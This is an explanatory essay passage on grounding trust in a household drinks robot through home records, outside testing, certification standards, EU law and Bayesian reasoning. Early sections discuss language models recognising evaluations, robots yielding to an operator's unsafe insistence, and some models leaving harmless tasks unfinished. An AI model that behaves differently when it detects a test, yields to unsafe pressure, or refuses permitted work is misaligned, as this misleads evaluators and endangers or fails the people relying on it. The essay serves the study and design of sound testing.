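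Records of real use provide stronger evidence, because software gains nothing by distinguishing tests from use if every trip is recorded. ICCT (2014) compiled road measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, totalling more than 140 hours and 6,400 kilometres. By then, a European working group was preparing to add road measurements to the approval process for new cars. Such records can reveal a gap between test results and real use, whether it comes from easy test conditions or something else, but they may not show the cause.

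Records of use have to come from something the maker doesn't control. Regulators already required Volkswagen's cars to carry a diagnostic system that monitored the pollution controls, yet only outside instruments exposed the gap between emissions in tests and on the road. A robot's own log may have the same weakness. Records of use also reveal a fault only after it has occurred in somebody's home, which is acceptable for a badly washed cup but not for a serious scald.

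### Looking inside

Engineers can also examine how the robot works and search for anything that responds to signs of a test. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched 926 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. They also found a timer-based one in a Fiat. Domke and Burger, who have analysed engine software for years, say that courts later accepted most of the suspicious logic Domke found as defeat devices.

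Inspecting a system's internals can reveal a difference that no outside test has triggered. But Contag and colleagues were looking for a kind of code they already understood, and they relied on technical documents shared among car enthusiasts. A robot run by a language model has no line of code that means "this is a test". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead describes a simple statistical detector trained on the internal activity of six models. It could tell test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

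Such a detector shows that the model contains the information, but the model may not act on it. To find out whether it does, researchers can suppress the signal and run the test again. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing such signals changed behaviour that matters for safety. If a robot did worse with the signal suppressed, its earlier good results would have depended at least partly on recognising the test. This method is close to observing the robot unannounced in a laboratory, provided the researchers have found the right signal and disturbed nothing else.

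The woman can't do any of this herself. If she relies on engineers who have, her trust becomes partly externally grounded.

### When approval and good conduct come apart

A robot that has learned to please people will reveal this when pleasing them is the wrong thing to do. Alt tested this by having the operator insist after a model refused. In one task, the operator asked the model to put a Salmonella culture in a fridge meant for other supplies and, when it refused, said the fridge was fine. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave in during nine of ten episodes of one version of the task, although the operator had told it nothing new about the danger.

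The results for Claude Fable 5.2 show why testers should insist after a refusal. When it controlled the robot step by step, it followed the dangerous instruction straight away in only 2 of 220 episodes, but did so in 54 more after the operator insisted. A test that ended at the first refusal would have put the model's failure rate at 1% rather than 25%.

Refusal alone doesn't prove good judgement. Two OpenAI models never gave way in 1,131 episodes in which the operator insisted, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless robot-control tasks unfinished, partly because of technical failures in the simulator. Each dangerous request should therefore be paired with a similar harmless one. The woman could ask the robot to balance a full cup of tea on the narrow arm of her chair, and tell it not to fuss if it refuses. She could then ask it to put an empty plastic beaker there. A robot with good judgement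 should refuse to place the tea both times, but should place the beaker.

These paired requests work well for exposing a robot that has only learned to please the person in front of it, but less well for one that recognises the request as a test, because it can work out that the tester would approve of a refusal. A certifier would do better to hide such requests in the robot's ordinary work, and to change them often enough that a maker can't train its robot on the answers.

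## How outside verification produces trust, and how it combines with a record

Few owners could search a robot's software for signs that it recognises a test, or measure how hard its arm can hit. The woman in the chair depends on other people for such checks, and usually sees only the mark they leave on the robot's base. How much that mark should add to her own record depends on what those people checked and how, which varies widely between marks.

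### From a hazard to a mark

The work begins with a hazard analysis, a list of the ways the robot could hurt somebody. For each hazard, engineers estimate how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. They then change the design to remove the danger if they can, add protective devices if they can't, and warn the user about whatever risk is left. The maker might guard against scalds by putting a lid on the cup and adding a sensor that stops the robot when a person's arm is in its path.

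ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades the reliability of such protection from a to e. Where an injury would be serious and people are often exposed to the hazard, the protection must reach grade d if they could probably avoid it, and grade e if they could hardly avoid it. The woman's daughter might pull her arm away from a tilting cup, but the woman may be too slow, so a robot that is good enough for the daughter's home may not be good enough for her mother's.

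Grade d means the protection fails dangerously less than once in a million hours of operation. A million hours is about 114 years, too long to test a robot, so assessors calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts, how the parts are connected, and which faults the system can detect in itself.

Outside verification can cover much rarer harms than watching the robot can. Suppose the robot has two sensors for detecting arms, and each misses one arm in 1,000. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors will miss the same arm only once in a million times. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 trials without a miss to support the claim about each sensor, but 3 million to support the claim about the pair directly. The smaller number of trials is enough only if the misses are unrelated. If one miss in twenty comes from something that blinds both sensors, such as steam from the cup,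 the pair will miss about one arm in 20,000.

In the European Union, the maker collects the analysis and test results in a technical file, signs a declaration that the machine complies with the law, and attaches the CE mark. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists the procedures under machinery law, which range from internal production control, where the maker does the checking, to type-examination, where an outside body examines a specimen of the design. Most machines need only internal production control. A four-digit number after the letters CE means that an outside body took part. Without a number, the maker may have been the only one who checked, and the woman's trust in the mark is then mostly trust in the maker.

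Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that SGS Fimko, an outside testing firm in Finland, had certified its MR-1 industrial arm to ISO 13849-1 and to ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots. The arm can move at up to 10 metres per second and slows down when it detects something nearby, and its safety features are rated grade d. But ISO 10218-1 treats a robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025), so a certificate for the arm doesn't settle whether it is safe with whatever the customer attaches to it, such as a knife.

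### Standards for robots at the end of 2026

Industrial robots have the most developed standards. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 added cybersecurity requirements and a test for the maximum force that some robots can exert, as ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* explains. The standard doesn't apply to service robots or household products.

The drinks robot is a mobile servant robot, so it comes under ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal-care robots. In June 2026, ISO had a replacement in the approval phase. The new edition covers service robots in personal and commercial use, and bases some of its requirements on the conditions under which a robot and a person may touch.

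Robots that have to balance are a harder case. Cutting the power with an emergency stop makes an ordinary robot safer, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds, and a safety engineer in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* warns that one could crush a person. Neura Robotics, a German maker, says its 176-pound humanoid will try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, will collapse onto itself. That may be a good design, but outside assessors don't yet have an agreed international standard for judging it.

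ISO is writing a safety standard for humanoid robots, ISO 25785-1. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that the project won approval in May 2025, involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries and is due to publish in about May 2028. By June 2026 ISO had reached a committee draft. The draft covers only workplaces closed to the public, and for household robots it refers readers to other standards such as ISO 13482. It also excludes hazards from dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acid, and someone will still have to decide whether boiling tea counts as one.

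China has moved faster, with six national standards for humanoids that take effect on 1 April 2027. In Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), one of the drafters explains them using a task much like the drinks robot's, in which a humanoid picks up a cup of water and hands it to a seated person two metres away. The standards recommend that a robot move no faster than 0.5 metres per second near people. They also require it to grasp rigid objects with one arm in at least 90% of attempts, and objects that deform or break easily in at least 85%.

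The drafter describes these figures as a minimum. A robot that only just meets them could fail to grasp one mug in ten, which at four cups a day is a failure every two or three days. Even a 99% success rate might be too low for a busy machine, since Rachman and colleagues calculate that it would mean 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) describes a first international test standard for walking robots, which likewise has robots demonstrate their performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles. Such tests let buyers compare robots, but they don't show that a robot is safe beside somebody's arm. A buyer who sees only that a robot "meets the national standard" may not realize this.

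Researchers have been slow to take up existing safety standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found more work on physical safety than on standards or cybersecurity.

### European law in transition

European law on robots is changing in several steps. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. (Many household appliances come under electrical safety law instead, and it might take a lawyer to say which regime covers a drinks robot.)

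The regulation makes outside assessment compulsory for six categories of product. Most are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts, but according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* they include safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If the drinks robot kept learning when to stop for an arm while it worked in the woman's home, its stopping system would need an outside assessor. If a simple distance sensor stopped it and machine learning did everything else, the maker could probably do the assessment itself. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a system that the maker trains once and then freezes.

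The rules on AI apply later. The EU amended its AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, gives the new dates in its own *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Rules for AI systems in listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI built into products apply from 2 August 2028. For machinery, the requirements will appear only in the Machinery Regulation, once the European Commission has added them.

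The Commission has until August 2028 to do so. Until then, makers may follow standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines comply, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that a standard can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. It gives the example of a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and never brakes, leaving no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the software was at fault. Ordinary machinery safety law still applies to that forklift, but there is no binding duty to deal with faults specific to AI.

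A product that contains high-risk AI does not always need an outside assessor. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that if product law lets a maker assess its own product against agreed standards, adding high-risk AI does not by itself remove that option.

### Trust in the evaluation

Since marks can stand for such different amounts of work, the woman needs to know what makes a mark worth believing. Jacovi and Miller argue that this kind of trust is essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. If she trusts the robot because it passed, she is assuming that it couldn't have passed unless it could keep its contract with her.

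That assumption can fail even when everyone is honest. If her contract with the robot is that it won't scald her, a test of how often it grasps a mug measures something else. Jacovi and Miller make a similar point about fairness. No system can satisfy all the formal measures of fairness at once, so passing one doesn't establish fairness in general.

They describe three ways to evaluate a system: expert opinion, data from real use, and test sets. An expert may be well informed, but she isn't vulnerable to the robot as its owner is, since she won't be sitting under the cup. Data from real use are realistic, but nobody controls which situations occur. Test sets are less realistic, but testers can choose them to examine one contract closely. For example, a laboratory could run 500 trips past a dummy arm in different sleeves and lighting, a set of trips no household would produce. For the drinks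 robot, a certifier would do well to combine such tests with data from homes.

The likelihood ratio lets buyers compare schemes. Suppose a scheme passes 98% of trustworthy robots and 20% of untrustworthy ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a robot is trustworthy by 4.9. If the scheme passes every robot that applies, a pass multiplies the odds by 1, so the mark gives buyers no information. Certifiers could help buyers by publishing how many products they refuse, although a low figure might also mean that weak products never apply.

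### Whether labels change trust

Certification labels seem to raise trust, at least when people imagine using a system. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about AI systems in low- and high-stakes situations. A label significantly increased trust and willingness to use the system, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but they were harder to reassure about how well a system performs. The woman's main worry, a spill, is about performance.

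Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on who issues the label. In *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but people who trusted the issuing institution trusted the system more. People most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

The two results are compatible if a label mainly passes on the trust people already have in its issuer. They also fit the interviews in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) with seven people who build AI systems and seven who are subject to decisions made with them. Interviewees' trust in a system depended more on the people around it than on its features. For example, a patient may trust a medical system because they trust the doctor who uses it. The sample was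 small, and the researchers found many of the interviewees through colleagues and friends. Still, the woman may trust the drinks robot mainly because her nurse recommended it.

None of this shows that the added trust is warranted. Participants who rate an imagined system risk nothing, and if a label raises trust equally in good and bad systems, it makes people's trust more accurate only if good systems are more likely to carry it. A better experiment would put real money at stake and let participants find out that one issuer tests carefully while another sells its seal. If their reliance didn't change, they would be responding to the look of the seal. Researchers could test a nurse's endorsement the same way, by telling some participants that she had used the robot for a year and others that she had only read the brochure.

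### The case for trusting institutions

Bran Knowles and John Richards think research on trust in AI has concentrated too much on individual users. In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), they argue that members of the public can't assess the many AI systems that affect them, and often don't know which systems those are. People can't assess aircraft or medicines either, but they trust them because they believe that somebody sets rules, inspects and punishes offenders. Knowles and Richards trace public distrust of AI to the lack of comparable regulation. They say that documentation of how an AI system works should be written for outside auditors, who can use it, and that the public needs to see that auditing and enforcement are happening.

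*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure, alleged that its humanoid robots could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Figure has rejected his allegations. Someone who watched one of the robots fold towels for a month would not know who was right, but a laboratory with a force gauge could measure the force in a morning.

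The argument works best for hazards like that one. It works less well for the sill at the kitchen door, which the woman knows about but no regulator does. An institution also has to be trustworthy, and she can't easily observe that either. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt make a related criticism, that the EU's approach to AI confuses trustworthiness with a level of risk that experts find acceptable. People exposed to the risk may reasonably disagree with the experts.

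### How certification fails

Companies often choose and pay the certifiers who judge them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested the effects of this arrangement in a field experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors reported many emissions as just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories in this group also polluted less.

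A careless verifier can do as much harm as a biased one. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system, which allowed the implants to carry the CE mark. TÜV visited the company eight times, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected its business records or had the implants tested. TÜV has said that PIP deceived it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force gave certifiers no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A patient who saw the mark would probably have assumed that somebody had tested the implant.

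A lax scheme can even attract untrustworthy applicants. Benjamin Edelman compared websites with a well-known privacy seal to sites without it, and found that the certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The seal was easy to get and most useful to sites that people had reason to doubt. Its likelihood ratio was below 1, so seeing it should have made a shopper more suspicious.

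An honest and careful certifier can still be wrong if its test is narrow or predictable, as it was with Volkswagen's diesels. Even a sound result applies only to the product the certifier examined, which may differ from the one in use a year later. ZDNet Korea reports that ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, while a robot's maker may change its software every month.

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine may have to assess it again. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the term was defined with fast-changing technology in mind. The definition covers digital changes, but only those that the maker did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. A maker's own scheduled update may therefore fall outside it, even if the update changes how the robot carries every cup. American regulators have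 tried another approach with medical devices that use AI. The maker describes in advance which changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and the regulator approves this plan along with the device. If the drinks robot's maker had such a plan, the woman could at least learn whether it covered last night's update.

### A certificate as a starting belief

The woman can use the certificate to decide what to expect before the first cup, and then use her own record to revise that expectation.

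In the Beta model, someone with no idea what to expect starts with one imagined success and one imagined failure. After seeing 100 clean deliveries, they should put the chance of a spill on the next trip at 1/102, or about 1%. Suppose a certifier's work justifies starting with 999 imagined successes and one imagined failure instead. This is a Beta(1, 999) distribution for the failure rate, with a mean of 1/1,000, or 0.1%. After the same 100 deliveries, the expected chance of a spill is 1/1,100, or about 0.09%.

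The second starting point is what someone would believe after starting with no idea how reliable the robot is and watching 998 clean deliveries. If the laboratory ran 998 clean trips in conditions just like the woman's home, she is justified in starting there, and the certificate has saved her about eight months of watching. If the conditions were so different that each trip provides half as much evidence, the laboratory's record counts as 499 trips.

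Such a strong start can also make her ignore what she sees. If the robot spilled the very first cup, her expected spill rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%. She should react more than that, because her own record with the robot is also evidence about whether the certificate is sound. Suppose she is 95% confident that it is, and would know nothing about the robot if it weren't. A spill on the first trip is 500 times as likely if the certificate is worthless (0.5 against 0.001), so her confidence in it should fall from 95% to about 4%. If the first 100 deliveries are clean instead, her confidence should rise above 99.9%.

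Choosing a whole curve for the starting belief is difficult, because few assessors could defend 999 imagined successes rather than 600. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed for safety-critical software in a 2011 paper, requires the assessor to state only what she can justify, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. Of all the starting beliefs consistent with that statement, the method uses the one that gives the worst answer.

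Let *θ* be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most *ε*. In the worst case, a good robot is only just good enough and has failure rate *ε*, while a bad one has some higher rate *y*. After *n* clean trips, the expected chance of failure on the next trip is

[*θ ε* (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *θ*) *y* (1 − *y*)<sup>*n*</sup>] / [*θ* (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *θ*) (1 − *y*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

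and the method picks the *y* that makes this as large as possible. A very bad robot would probably have failed by now, and a slightly bad one does little harm, so the worst value of *y* lies in between. With *θ* at 90% and *ε* at 0.1%, the three approaches compare as follows.

| Clean trips so far | No idea at the start | Certificate taken as Beta(1, 999) | Conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
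| 0 | 50% | 0.10% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.10% | 0.47% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.10% |

Before the first trip, the conservative figure is almost useless because the assessor hasn't ruled out a robot that spills every time. A hundred clean trips rule that out, and the figure falls to a seventh of what the same record would support without the certificate. A short record and a modest certificate are therefore worth much more together than either is alone. Watching more trips after that hardly lowers the figure, which levels off near 0.1% for a long time because the assessor has never claimed that a good robot does better than that.

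Zhao and colleagues applied the same approach to road tests of self-driving cars, the problem that Kalra and Paddock studied. Like any Bayesian method, it can't correct a false claim at the start. If the assessor is 90% confident only because she copied the figure from the maker's brochure, the calculation won't reveal that the figure is unsupported.

### Combining several sources

The woman also hears from neighbours and knows something about the robot's maker. A model called FIRE, which Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) designed for software agents that have to choose trading partners, combines four sources of this kind:

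- direct experience, meaning the agent's own past dealings with the partner
- role, such as belonging to the same company or profession
- witnesses, who report their own dealings with the partner
- certified references, which the partner collects from past clients and presents itself

Each source gives a trust value between −1 and 1. FIRE multiplies it by a fixed weight for that kind of source and by a reliability between 0 and 1, which for direct experience rises as ratings accumulate and falls if they disagree. The overall value is the weighted average

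*T* = Σ *W*<sub>k</sub> *ρ*<sub>k</sub> *T*<sub>k</sub> / Σ *W*<sub>k</sub> *ρ*<sub>k</sub>

where *W*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of source *k*, *ρ*<sub>k</sub> its reliability and *T*<sub>k</sub> its trust value. In the designers' simulations, direct experience and role had a weight of 2, witnesses 1 and certified references 0.5. References get the least because the partner chooses which ones to show. "Certified" here means only that a digital signature prevents the partner from altering them. They are closer to the testimonials in an advertisement than to a laboratory's certificate.

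Suppose the drinks robot arrives with excellent references (0.9) and a fairly good report from the neighbours (0.6), both fully reliable, and that role is left out. The woman's direct experience has no reliability yet, so her trust is 0.70. After a poor month, her experience has a value of −0.2 and a reliability of 0.9, and her trust falls to 0.21. Her experience now has more weight than the other two sources combined.

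This is sensible for wet saucers, but not for every danger. The weights stay the same whatever the woman is worried about, and reliability can rise to nearly its maximum after about ten consistent ratings. She learns very little from ten dry saucers about a scald that might happen once in 10,000 trips, yet FIRE would let her own experience far outweigh a laboratory's findings on scalds. A better model would set the weights separately for each contract, according to what each source is good at showing.

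| | Watching the robot at home | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|
| Rare harms | Weak: a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trips | Can reach much rarer harms by analysing parts and backups, if the assumptions hold |
| Local fit | Strong: includes her own rug, sill and habits | Limited to the conditions that the testers chose |
| Speed | Takes weeks to build up, but can reveal a loose tray within days | Available on the first day, but slow to register a new fault |
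| Cost | Her attention, and any spills while she learns | Expensive for the maker, but thousands of buyers share the cost |
| Ease of deception | A friendly manner or a hidden operator can mislead her, though spills on her lap are hard to hide | A maker can exploit a predictable test or a compliant certifier, though surprise checks and inspection of the software make this harder |

### Widening permission in stages

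A person who doesn't yet trust a robot can give it a less dangerous task and watch it work. This lets her keep collecting evidence, which she couldn't do if she sent the robot away.

Kevin Reese, a safety engineer at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, recommends this approach for the whole industry. Reese, who leads the ISO project on balancing robots, said in a talk covered by ZDNet Korea that humanoids should begin in enclosed work cells, then share space with trained workers, and only later work in close contact with people. He would put homes last, because they may contain babies and pets and nobody controls who comes near the robot. He also said that trust comes from a robot's operating history, not faith. His company sells robots to warehouses rather than homes, so the advice suits its business, but the reasoning still holds.

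The woman could set her own stages by how much harm a spill would do. At each stage, she would weigh that harm against the value of a delivery, as before, to find the highest spill rate she can accept. She would then use the rule of three to find how many trips without a spill she needs.

| What the robot may do | Harm of a spill, compared with the value of a delivery | Highest acceptable spill rate | Clean trips needed | Time at four cups a day |
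|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring lukewarm tea to a side table | 9 times | 10% | 30 | About a week |
| Bring hot tea to a side table | 99 times | 1% | 300 | 11 weeks |
| Set hot tea down beside her arm | 10,000 times | 0.01% | 30,000 | 20 years |

Trips with lukewarm tea can count towards the second stage, since the robot carries the cup the same way whatever the tea's temperature. They count less towards the third, where her arm is a new obstacle.

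She can't reach the third stage with her record alone, but she can by combining it with outside evidence about a different failure. Suppose a spill can scald her only if the robot also fails to notice her arm. Her 300 clean trips suggest that it spills on fewer than 1 in 100. If a laboratory has shown that the robot's sensors miss fewer than 1 arm in 1,000, and the two failures are unrelated, the risk of a scald is below about 1 in 100,000. That is well within her limit, and neither piece of evidence could have established it alone. The engineers should still check that steam or a dark room can't cause both failures together.

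The robot should also be allowed to do less when the evidence gets weaker. After an update that changes how it moves, the woman could send it back to the side table for a few weeks, and after a spill she could go back to lukewarm tea. Regulators can do the same on a larger scale. California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and carrying the public. When Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes, the state barred them from freeways but still allowed them on city streets.
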